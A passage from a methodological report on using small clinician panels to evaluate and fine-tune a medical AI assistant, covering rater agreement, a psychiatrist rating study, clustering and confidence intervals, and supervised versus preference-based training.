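Agreement between experts can also give a rough estimate of how often they are right. Suppose that one output in each pair is truly better and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. A majority of three experts is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

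| Agreement between two experts | Accuracy of one expert | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 73% |
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 71% | 82% | 92% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The 71% row is realistic. GDPval's specialists agreed at about that rate, and OpenAI has reported 71 to 77% agreement among clinicians who judged replies in sensitive conversations. On these assumptions, a three-person panel is fairly dependable even when agreement looks mediocre.

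The assumptions are strong, though. The equation has a second solution, in which each expert is right only 18% of the time. Experts who usually make the same mistake agree just as often as experts who are usually right, so the votes alone can't distinguish the two cases.

A bias that affects only some pairs is more likely. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs the worse output is longer and more polished, and each clinician picks the better one only 20% of the time. On the other pairs, each is right 90% of the time. Two clinicians will then agree on 79% of all pairs. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 88% for each clinician and 96% for a majority of three, but the true figures are 76% and 80%. Adding clinicians would make the majority wrong more often on the pairs where the worse output is more polished.

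The calculation uses the same reasoning as the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which says that larger juries are more likely to reach the right verdict if each member votes independently and is right more often than not. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that the theorem's assumptions about error often don't hold in practice.

When judges' errors are correlated, their votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of about 0.21 among ten judge models. Their ten votes were therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes and finds that the best single judge did better than the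 panel. Clinicians share textbooks and training, so their errors may also be correlated, though human experts may have more varied blind spots than language models do. If clinicians' errors were as correlated as those of the ten judges, three clinicians would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a new group of human experts rescored 30 cases that earlier expert panels had scored. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.40 for the diagnosis, 0.29 for safety and only 0.11 for the list of alternative diagnoses. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 cases, but they suggest that a different panel might have reached noticeably different results.

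The formula also fails if some pairs have no better output. Suppose clinicians always agree on half of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest, where the outputs are equally good. They will agree 75% of the time, and the formula will put each clinician's accuracy at 85%, even though half the pairs have no correct answer. Such pairs also make it hard to check the experts. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that when most comparisons are close calls, careful and careless annotators produce similar data, so a checker needs many more examples to tell them apart.

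### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* also describes a model in which people disagree but every judgment is valid, whereas the discussion so far has treated disagreement as a sign that someone was wrong. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that psychiatrists disagree in this way when they judge AI responses about mental health.

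The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users whose problems included suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, which gave 360 responses. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Then each rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

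The table shows how well the psychiatrists agreed on each quality, and the average scores given by the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring of them. On every scale 5 is best, so a 5 for harm means no foreseeable harm.

| Quality | ICC | Alpha | Lowest and highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 2.13, 3.82 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 3.96, 4.78 |
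| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 3.78, 4.28 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 2.94, 4.19 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 3.69, 4.42 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 3.51, 4.20 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.54, 3.94 |

The ICC for every quality was below 0.40, which researchers commonly call poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is still only poor to fair.

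Experts disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. The researchers measured how far the three scores for each response lay from their average. The typical distance was 0.598 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The paper singles out suicide and self-harm as the worst, although responses about hallucinations were slightly higher, at 0.602. Suicide and self-harm accounted for seven of the ten most disputed responses but only a fifth of all responses. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

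Interviews afterwards suggested why the psychiatrists disagreed. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone and was lenient with safe but limited responses. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a cold, generic reply a failure even if it was safe. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and the many things an AI system cannot know about a user's circumstances.

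The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly over boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer in a slightly over-directive response, a judgment neither psychiatrist had made.

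Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not resolve it. The boundaries scores and the interviews support the first claim, but the evidence is not enough to support the second.

The reported ICCs measure absolute agreement, so they, like alpha, count differences in strictness as disagreement. The value of −0.203 for boundaries doesn't mean that C disliked the responses A liked, because C gave nearly all of them the same score. The responses may also have been too similar for a high ICC, since most of the averages in the table lie between 3.5 and 4.8. A study of preferences would remove the effect of strictness, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still choose the same response. These figures therefore don't show how often the three raters would have agreed on pairs.

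The paper also misreads its own harm scales. It interprets C's high harm scores as a judgment that the responses were especially harmful, and cites this as a sign of a consistent outlook. Under the definitions given to the psychiatrists, those scores mean that C found the responses less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did. If C instead read the scale backwards, some of the disagreement would be due to that error.

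No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how often each would have disagreed with their own earlier score. It also had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, all trained in the United States, so it can't separate the effect of a philosophy from one person's habits. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call their result an existence proof that needs repeating with other panels. The result is good evidence that qualified experts can apply different standards even after training together, but it doesn't show how common this is.

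### Do clearer criteria remove disagreement?

The opposing view is that experts disagree because the questions are vague. The strongest figures for this view come from *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks such as reading blueprints and preparing financial workbooks. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently checked one piece of AI work against a detailed rubric, marking every criterion pass or fail. They agreed 99.8% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.996, so the high agreement was not just a result of most criteria getting the same mark.

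Singh and colleagues say such agreement is to be expected, because the criteria are objective checks of things like calculated values and required fields. The test also covered only the criteria with higher weights. The experts were checking whether a document contained what the rubric's author had asked for, not judging whether it was good. One expert had already made the debatable choices about which criteria to include and how much each should count, and a second had reviewed them.

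Clear criteria can also help experts agree on clinical judgments. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations and decided whether the model had given in to the patient's pressure, a safety question that took more than looking up a number. Their kappa was 0.936.

Better wording would probably have helped the psychiatrists as well. Each level of their boundaries scale combined two criteria. A score of 2 meant the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. A response that recommended care and stayed within its role but never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have brought A and C close to full agreement on what each response contained. They would still have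 disagreed about whether a response without a disclaimer is acceptable.

Clear criteria often move a disagreement from the graders to the rubric writers. All six clinicians can agree that an output fails to mention an INR test and still differ on whether it should lose ten points or be ruled out altogether. High agreement on the criteria also doesn't guarantee that the total is a good measure of quality. The lawyers in JudgmentBench had detailed rubrics, but their scores favored the better document little more often than chance. To find out how much the rubric's author matters, the team can have two clinicians set the weights separately and check whether the same version of the assistant scores best with both sets of weights.

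### What each protocol reveals

A single reference answer hides disagreement between experts because it records only its writer's approach. All outputs are then graded as if that approach were correct.

Pairwise preferences show that experts disagree, but not why. A two-to-one vote may mean that one clinician overlooked something, that the outputs were nearly equal, or that the clinicians value different things. The repeated comparisons in the team's plan can help distinguish between these causes. If all the clinicians shared the same standards and differed only through carelessness or close calls, each would agree with their own earlier choices about as often as with a colleague's. If they instead repeated their own choices 90% of the time but matched one another only 71% of the time, most of that gap would reflect stable differences between clinicians, though some could come from remembering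 their earlier choices.

This comparison needs repeats drawn at random from all the pairs. The fatigue check repeats pairs chosen because everyone agreed on them, and using those pairs here would make the clinicians look more consistent than they are.

### Settling disputes or preserving them

When three clinicians judge each pair and any two of them agree 71% of the time, about 44 of the 100 prompts will end in a two-to-one vote. Discussing each of these for 20 minutes would take nearly 15 of the panel's 60 hours.

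Written reasons are the easiest way to decide which disagreements to discuss. If the clinician in the minority wrote "B delays the blood test" and the other two mentioned only tone, those two may have missed a danger, and a short discussion could settle it. If all three noticed the delay but disagreed about how much it mattered, discussion is less likely to help. Because the reasons aren't fully reliable, they are better for choosing which disagreements to discuss than for resolving them.

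Adjudication, in which the experts discuss a case or a further expert decides it, works best on questions of fact. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that more discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgment, that one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible philosophy, and that there may have been no correct answer. These are good objections to forcing agreement on values, but they don't apply to factual questions such as whether clarithromycin interacts with warfarin. In either case, the team should keep the votes from before the discussion, because a unanimous final verdict can hide the experts' initial disagreement.

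When two approaches are sound, the team can write a reference answer for each. Graders should then give an output the better of its two scores, because averaging them would penalise an output for following one approach well. Writing a second reference for all 100 prompts would take 50 hours, so it makes sense only for prompts where the clinicians recommend different care. Someone also has to check that both approaches are acceptable, because a flawed reference would lead graders to reward a mistake.

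Keeping the full distribution of votes takes no extra work once the team has collected them. A developer can train a model to predict that two thirds of clinicians will prefer A, instead of recording A as the winner, and an auditor can send disputed outputs for closer review. But three votes show only roughly how clinicians are split. Even if clinicians were equally likely to choose either output, all three would pick the same one a quarter of the time.

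Majority votes are especially risky for safety verdicts, because one clinician may have noticed something that two others missed. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, requiring all the judge models to approve a response seemed to match the stricter clinician better than a majority vote did, though the paper treats this as a hypothesis to test on more cases. The team could have someone review any output that even one clinician calls unsafe, but this would cause more false alarms. If each of three clinicians independently calls 5% of safe outputs unsafe, 14% of safe outputs will go to review.

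The most ambitious remedy is to model each school of thought separately. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their approach before they start, so that each rating can be traced to an approach. They also point to jury learning, in which a model predicts how different annotators would vote and the developer chooses whose predicted votes count. A crisis line could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. The choice is less obvious for a general chatbot, because its developer can't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

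Six clinicians are too few to model each school of thought separately. If they were split evenly among three schools, each school would have only two people, and the team couldn't distinguish the school's shared views from the two clinicians' personal preferences. The team can still ask all six to state their approach before they begin, and then check whether the new version of the assistant wins with each group or leads overall because of just one.

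## Statistics for a panel of a few experts

Suppose the new version of the assistant wins 60% of the clinicians' comparisons. It may be better, or the team may have picked prompts that suited it or six clinicians who happen to prefer its style. The textbook margin of error covers only random variation in individual votes, so it can be far too narrow for a panel of six.

### How many votes a win rate needs

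In the simplest case, every vote is independent of the others. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two equal versions, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). If the true win rate is p and there are no ties, the number of comparisons they need is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

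| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |

Detecting a 55% win rate takes four times as many comparisons as detecting a 60% win rate, because the margin over 50% is half as large. By this estimate, the clinicians' 300 first-time comparisons are plenty for a 60% win rate but far too few for 55%. The 60 repeats add little information about the win rate, because a clinician who judges the same pair again will usually make the same choice.

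### Fifty votes from one clinician

The formula treats the votes as if 300 clinicians had each judged one pair, but the plan has six clinicians judging 50 pairs each. If one of them dislikes long answers and the new version's answers are longer, that preference will bias all 50 of that clinician's votes against the new version.

Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

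design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per clinician and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same clinician on different prompts. With 50 votes per clinician and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 300 votes therefore carry about as much information as 300 / 3.45 ≈ 87 independent votes.

At a 60% win rate, even a correlation of 0.05 means that clinicians' personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. One clinician might prefer the new version 49% of the time in the long run and another 71%, which is a plausible difference between doctors.

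| ρ | Effective votes from 300 | 95% interval around 60% | Most that six clinicians could ever provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 54–66% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 201 | 53–67% | 600 |
| 0.05 | 87 | 50–70% | 120 |
| 0.10 | 51 | 47–73% | 60 |
| 0.20 | 28 | 42–78% | 30 |

The last column is 6/ρ. Having the six clinicians judge more pairs can't remove the uncertainty about whether another six would have different preferences. If the true win rate is 60% and ρ is 0.05, the planned votes have only a 46% chance of showing a significant lead. Unlimited votes from the same six would raise that to 59%.

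*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) works out this limit for medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. One such trial was meant to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, but the region had only 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm. At the high end of the plausible correlations, no number of mothers per team would have been enough.

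They also offer a quick check, which is that the number of groups must exceed the number of independent observations needed multiplied by ρ. For the clinicians that is 194 × 0.05 = 9.7, so the team would need at least ten. Ten clinicians would each have to make more than 600 comparisons, but twenty would need to make only 18 each, provided every vote was on a different prompt. Those 360 comparisons would take 60 hours, the same as the present plan.

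JudgmentBench gives a rough idea of ρ among experts. Its lawyers chose the higher-level output in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. Yang and colleagues calculated an interval of 62.2% to 71.5%, keeping each lawyer's votes together. That is about twice as wide as 1,530 independent votes would give, which implies a design effect of nearly 4. With an average of 30 comparisons per lawyer, ρ would be about 0.1. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because some lawyers did more comparisons than others and each judged linked pairs from the same three documents. Even so, a ρ of 0.05 doesn't look pessimistic.

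The same study's length experiment had as many votes as the clinicians' plan and twice as many judges. Even so, the interval for the 27-point drop in the excellent output's win rate ran from 11 to 41 points. If the votes had been independent, it would have run from roughly 19 to 34.

### Three votes on one prompt

Votes on the same prompt are also correlated. If the new version omits the INR test, all three clinicians who see that answer are likely to vote against it. Suppose two clinicians agree on 71% of pairs, as GDPval's specialists did. With a 60% win rate, they would agree on 52% by chance, so the correlation between their votes is (0.71 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.40. With three votes per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.8, so 300 votes provide about as much information as 167 independent votes.

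Together, the two kinds of clustering give a design effect of 1 + 2.45 + 0.80 = 4.25, which leaves about 71 effective votes and an interval of 49% to 71%.

If the team only wanted to know which version did better on these 100 prompts, it could ignore the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger set. That makes sense for an assistant that will soon answer other patients.

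Prompts can also come in related groups. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test, which asks several questions about each passage, tripled once the calculation allowed for shared passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems built from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. If the clinicians' 100 prompts were ten variations on each of ten cases, they would be equivalent to a much smaller sample of unrelated prompts.

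Some of the correlation within a prompt comes from the particular answers the models happened to write. Miller shows that averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an example with right-or-wrong questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it in half. The team can get some of this benefit without more expert time by showing each of the three clinicians a different pair of answers from a fresh run.

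### What averaging removes

A win rate combines votes on many prompts. A dependable score for a single output is harder to get, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows how many raters it takes. If one rater's scores have reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability:

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.20, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.43, a panel of six 0.60 and a panel of 16 0.80. By the same formula, the panel that judged mental health responses would have needed ten psychiatrists to reach 0.80 on active listening and 42 to reach it on boundaries.

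The clinicians would need something like 0.80 to pick out the ten worst answers for repair, but not to compare the two versions overall.

The formula works because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. Errors that all the raters share remain in the average, and they raise the measured reliability by making the scores more alike. Suppose that 10% of the variation in scores reflects quality, 10% reflects a shared liking for long answers and 80% is individual noise. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.20, and the average score of 16 raters has a respectable reliability of 0.80, but quality accounts for only 40% of the variation in that average. Even with unlimited raters, that share would rise only to 50%.

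### The author of a reference answer

When the team grades outputs against reference answers, the results still depend on a few people, even though there are no votes to count. The new version's lead on the warfarin prompt reflects the two outputs, the grader, and what one clinician chose to put in the reference.

For the overall comparison, Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and averaging those differences. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting removes much of the variation this causes. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference on a 100-point scale takes 969 questions. The correct number is about 727, because the example's assumptions give the difference a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 Miller uses. Under the same assumptions, 100 questions are enough to reliably detect a difference of about eight points.

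With one reference per prompt, the team can't tell how much of the variation in these differences depends on who wrote the reference. Another clinician's answer might have reversed the verdict on warfarin, and the team couldn't see that in the data. Qiu describes a similar limit for test problems with one pass-or-fail outcome each, where luck in the attempt looks the same as a real difference between problems.

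This is why two clinicians answer 20 of the prompts. Graders score both versions' outputs against both references, and the team checks how closely the two sets of results match. Suppose the new version's lead varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of ten points, and the leads under the two references correlate at 0.6. Then about 60% of the variance comes from the prompts and outputs, and 40% from the reference authors and the grading.

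The team can use that split to decide what to write next. With one reference on each of 100 prompts, the average lead has a standard error of 1.0 point. Writing a second reference for every prompt would take another 50 hours and reduce the standard error to 0.89. Writing references for 100 new prompts would take the same time and reduce it to 0.71. New prompts are therefore a better use of the time for comparing versions overall, even when authors differ a good deal.

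Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of that split. A correlation of 0.6 from 20 prompts has an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. If the two references lead to the same preferred version on 16 of the 20, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. These estimates can show whether the choice of author matters very little or a great deal, but not which of the other 80 verdicts would change with another author.

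An author's habits can also bias all of their reference answers in the same direction. If a clinician always explains how two drugs interact, their answers will favour the wordier version on all 20 of their prompts, so scores cluster by author just as votes cluster by voter. If the team assigns prompts to authors at random, it can compare the new version's lead across authors. It should also vary which authors share a prompt. Six clinicians form 15 possible pairs, so 20 shared prompts can cover every pair at least once.

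### Calculating an interval from six people

Suppose the six clinicians each cast 50 votes, and the new version's win rates with them are 42%, 50%, 58%, 62%, 70% and 78%. The average is 60%, and the spread is about what a ρ of 0.05 would produce. The interval around that average depends heavily on the method used to calculate it.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treat all 300 votes as independent | 54–66% |
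| Cluster bootstrap over clinicians | 50.4–69.6% |
| t-interval on the six win rates | 46–74% |

A cluster bootstrap draws six clinicians at random from the panel of six, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate from all their votes. It does this thousands of times and uses the spread of the results to set a confidence interval. The method is popular because it needs few assumptions. With only six clinicians, though, it underestimates how much clinicians vary and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. If clinicians' win rates follow a bell curve, its 95% interval will contain the true value only about 87% of the time.

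Qiu found the same weakness with coding tasks from a few software projects. Bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four and 53% with two. Widening the ordinary interval using a design effect estimated from earlier results mostly solved the problem for average scores. But Qiu advises estimating the design effect from at least 15 sources, so six clinicians are too few to estimate it from their own data.

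The t-interval needs no estimate of ρ. The team treats each clinician's win rate as a single observation, divides the standard deviation of the six rates by √6, and multiplies by 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only six observations. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters and found that t-tests of this kind kept the false-alarm rate acceptable in nearly all of them. They also cite earlier work in which the method performed acceptably with as few as six clusters. However, the method has low power. With ρ at 0.05, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a lead only if the true win rate were about 68%.

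A t-interval can still be too narrow, because the clinicians judge overlapping sets of prompts. If those prompts happen to suit the new version, all six win rates will be too high together. A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of clustering at once by giving each clinician and each prompt its own adjustment:

log-odds that the new version wins = overall lead + clinician adjustment + prompt adjustment

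The model estimates how much the adjustments vary and widens the interval to match. With few clusters, it needs special corrections. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* puts the usual threshold at 30 to 40 clusters, several times the size of this panel. Thompson and colleagues recommend a version that, like the t-interval, uses a larger multiplier based on the number of clusters.

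Six clinicians also give a poor estimate of how much clinicians vary. If the true ρ is 0.05, nine panels in ten would produce an estimate between 0 and 0.12, and about one in 14 would produce exactly zero. When the estimate is zero, software may report a narrow interval, as if all clinicians had the same tastes.

Bayesian models reduce this risk by starting from a range of plausible values, called a prior, and updating it with the data. The team could use a prior that allows clinicians to differ about as much as the lawyers did. *LearnLM* (2024), a report on adapting Google's Gemini models for teaching, used Bayesian models with a level for individual raters because each expert assessed each system several times. *Skewed Score* (2025) shows how to build such models for pairwise comparisons, with separate effects for graders and items, though it demonstrates them only on simulated data.

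With six clinicians, the prior noticeably affects the answer, so the team should run the model with at least two reasonable priors and publish all the results. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) goes further and checks whether its findings hold under several defensible assumptions about readers and reference labels.

Leaving out one expert at a time is a useful check on any of these methods. In the example, the win rate falls to 56.4% without the most enthusiastic clinician and rises to 63.6% without the least enthusiastic, so the lead doesn't depend on any one person. This range is usually much narrower than a confidence interval and is not a substitute for one. In JudgmentBench, the result stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when any one lawyer was left out, but the confidence interval was more than six times as wide as that range.

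### Advice on error bars for model evaluations

Published recommendations differ on how to calculate the uncertainty in a score. Miller recommends the ordinary standard error, adjusted for clusters where necessary, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that this method relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples. In their simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time on tests of 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. When a model passes every question, the ordinary interval has zero width.

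For a simple pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes, or a basic Bayesian interval. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size. The test favored that model because the simulated data followed its assumptions. But they also tried data that broke the assumptions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the ordinary ones.

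For this panel, the disagreement matters less than the small number of clinicians. Moving from 92.5% to 95% coverage makes the interval about 10% wider, whereas allowing for there being only six clinicians roughly doubles its width. The t-interval is a sensible default for the main result, with a mixed-effects or Bayesian model as a check on the effect of prompts. The team should choose the method before it sees the votes. In the example, the bootstrap interval just excludes 50% and the t-interval does not, so a team that had already seen the votes might be tempted to choose the more favorable result.

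### More prompts or more clinicians?

If the team spreads its votes evenly, a single formula covers both kinds of clustering:

effective votes = 1 / (ρc / clinicians + ρp / prompts + (1 − ρc − ρp) / votes)

Here ρc is the correlation between votes by the same clinician (0.05) and ρp the correlation between votes on the same prompt (0.40). For six clinicians, 100 prompts and 300 votes, the three terms are 0.0083, 0.0040 and 0.0018, which again gives 71 effective votes. More than half of the uncertainty comes from having only six clinicians, even though the correlation within a prompt is much higher.

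If the total stays at 300 votes, six clinicians each judging the same 50 prompts would give 55 effective votes. One vote on each of 300 prompts would give 87, and twelve clinicians sharing the original 100 prompts would give 100.

Studies seem to disagree about whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once ranks systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that a fixed budget is sometimes better spent on fewer items, with as many as 100 responses on each.

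The studies conflict largely because they measure different things. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used ratings of offensive or unsafe text to compare a simulated model that matched human raters with a slightly worse one. Measures of how well a model reproduced the spread of opinion on each item often worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per item, since two or three people are too few to show how opinion divides. But on a large set of social media comments, one rating per comment was enough for measures based on the most common label. The clinicians want to know which version wins on average, so they should favour more prompts over more ratings per prompt.

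Pandita and colleagues also show that ignoring who gave each rating can lead an analyst to underestimate how many ratings are needed. People had labelled the comments in batches of 20. An analysis that treated their ratings as unrelated needed 500 ratings to find a significant difference in accuracy, but one that kept each batch together needed 2,500. Many public datasets don't record which ratings came from the same person, which makes this correction impossible. The clinicians' records should therefore include an anonymous code for each voter.

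### Spending the next ten hours

Once the clinicians have finished, another ten hours would yield 60 more comparisons. The table shows how many effective votes the team would then have, compared with 71 before the extra comparisons.

| Who judges | On the original prompts | On 60 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same six clinicians | 72 | 78 |
| One new clinician | 78 | 86 |
| Two new clinicians | 82 | 91 |

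Another ten hours from the same people on the same prompts would add almost nothing for this purpose. Five newcomers working two hours each on new prompts would do better still, raising the total to 95, but only if they needed no training. If each newcomer spent the first hour on instructions and practice, the total would be 85 with one newcomer, 88 with two and 83 with five.

To compare versions, a team should therefore divide its hours among more clinicians, each with new prompts, until training would take up too much of the time. Ten hours is enough for 20 reference answers, which should likewise come from new authors writing about new prompts. A second reference for an old prompt is worth the half hour when someone will act on the verdict for that particular prompt.

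The team should delay hiring only if the new version wins mainly where its answers are longer. In that case, the team should first compare padded answers with the originals. More votes would narrow the interval, but possibly around a preference for length.

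## Training a model on reference answers, on preferences, or on both

The clinicians' answers and votes can help improve the assistant as well as measure it. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model fits the training data badly. Training on reference answers uses a different loss from training on preferences, so the model learns different things from each.

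### The three losses

Supervised fine-tuning lowers this loss:

−E[log π(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the expert's answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. E is the average over the training set, and log is the natural logarithm. The model writes one word at a time, so log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per word.

A word in a reference answer adds 0.7 to the loss if the model gives it a 50% chance and 3.9 if the model gives it a 2% chance, regardless of how much the word matters to the patient. The loss is lowest when the model writes each kind of answer as often as the experts did. If a quarter of the clinicians' answers about warfarin leave out the INR test, training pulls the model towards leaving it out a quarter of the time.

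Preference tuning often starts with a reward model, which the developer trains to lower this loss:

−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

The expert chose output y⁺ over output y⁻, and r is the reward model's score for an output. The Bradley–Terry formula, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns a gap in scores into a probability. When Output A scores 1.4 and Output B scores 0, the loss is 0.22 if the clinician picked A and 1.62 if the clinician picked B.

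The developer then trains the language model to write outputs that score well without moving too far from where it started. The training maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for departing from it. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, give the known solution to this problem:

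π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π₁ is the ideal result of the training, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. The table applies it to the three warfarin outputs, using their earlier scores and invented starting probabilities.

| Output | Score | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
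|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, calls for an early INR test | 2.5 | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| A, lists signs of bleeding but delays the test | 1.4 | 30% | 60% | 69% |
| B, says no checks are needed | 0 | 69% | 34% | 10% |

C has the best score, but A is still the most common output because the model wrote it far more often to begin with. A small enough β would make C the most common, but lowering β would also magnify any mistake in the scores, such as a bonus for length. If the model had never written anything like C, C's probability would stay at zero whatever its score. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice a very rare output goes unscored because the model never produces it while outputs are being collected.

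Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above expresses an output's score through the change in its probability, and Z(x) cancels when the two outputs answer the same prompt. That leaves a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly:

−E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))]

At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the gap reaches 1 when the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one has grown about 22,000-fold. Across two 200-word outputs, this takes a change of only about 2.5% in the probability of each word.

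The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, so the model can lower it by making the rejected output less likely without making the chosen one any more likely. This makes preferences well suited to removing an unwanted behavior. For example, the review *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes how Banerjee and colleagues used DPO to stop a model from inventing references to patients' earlier scans. The preference pairs came from GPT-4, and the model's clinical accuracy did not fall.

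Training on preferences can also make a model better than the people it learned from, as it did with the Reddit summarizer. But the assistant can't learn to ask for an early INR test from a vote for A over B, because neither output mentions one. Somebody has to supply an output like C by sampling the assistant until one appears, taking one from another model, or writing one.

### A thousand training runs

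Raghavendra and colleagues ran the fullest study of how to divide a budget between written answers and preferences, with more than 1,000 training runs. They used Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on one task at a time: summarising, giving helpful replies, following precise instructions or solving school mathematics problems. Budgets went up to 20,000 examples. For each budget, written answers made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the data, and preferences made up the rest. The models were trained first on the written answers and then on the preferences with DPO.

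With fewer than about 1,000 examples, training on written answers alone worked best. With more data, mixtures of written answers and preferences worked best, and they generally improved as the share of preferences grew. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them written answers did as well as 20,000 with three quarters written answers. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than written answers alone.

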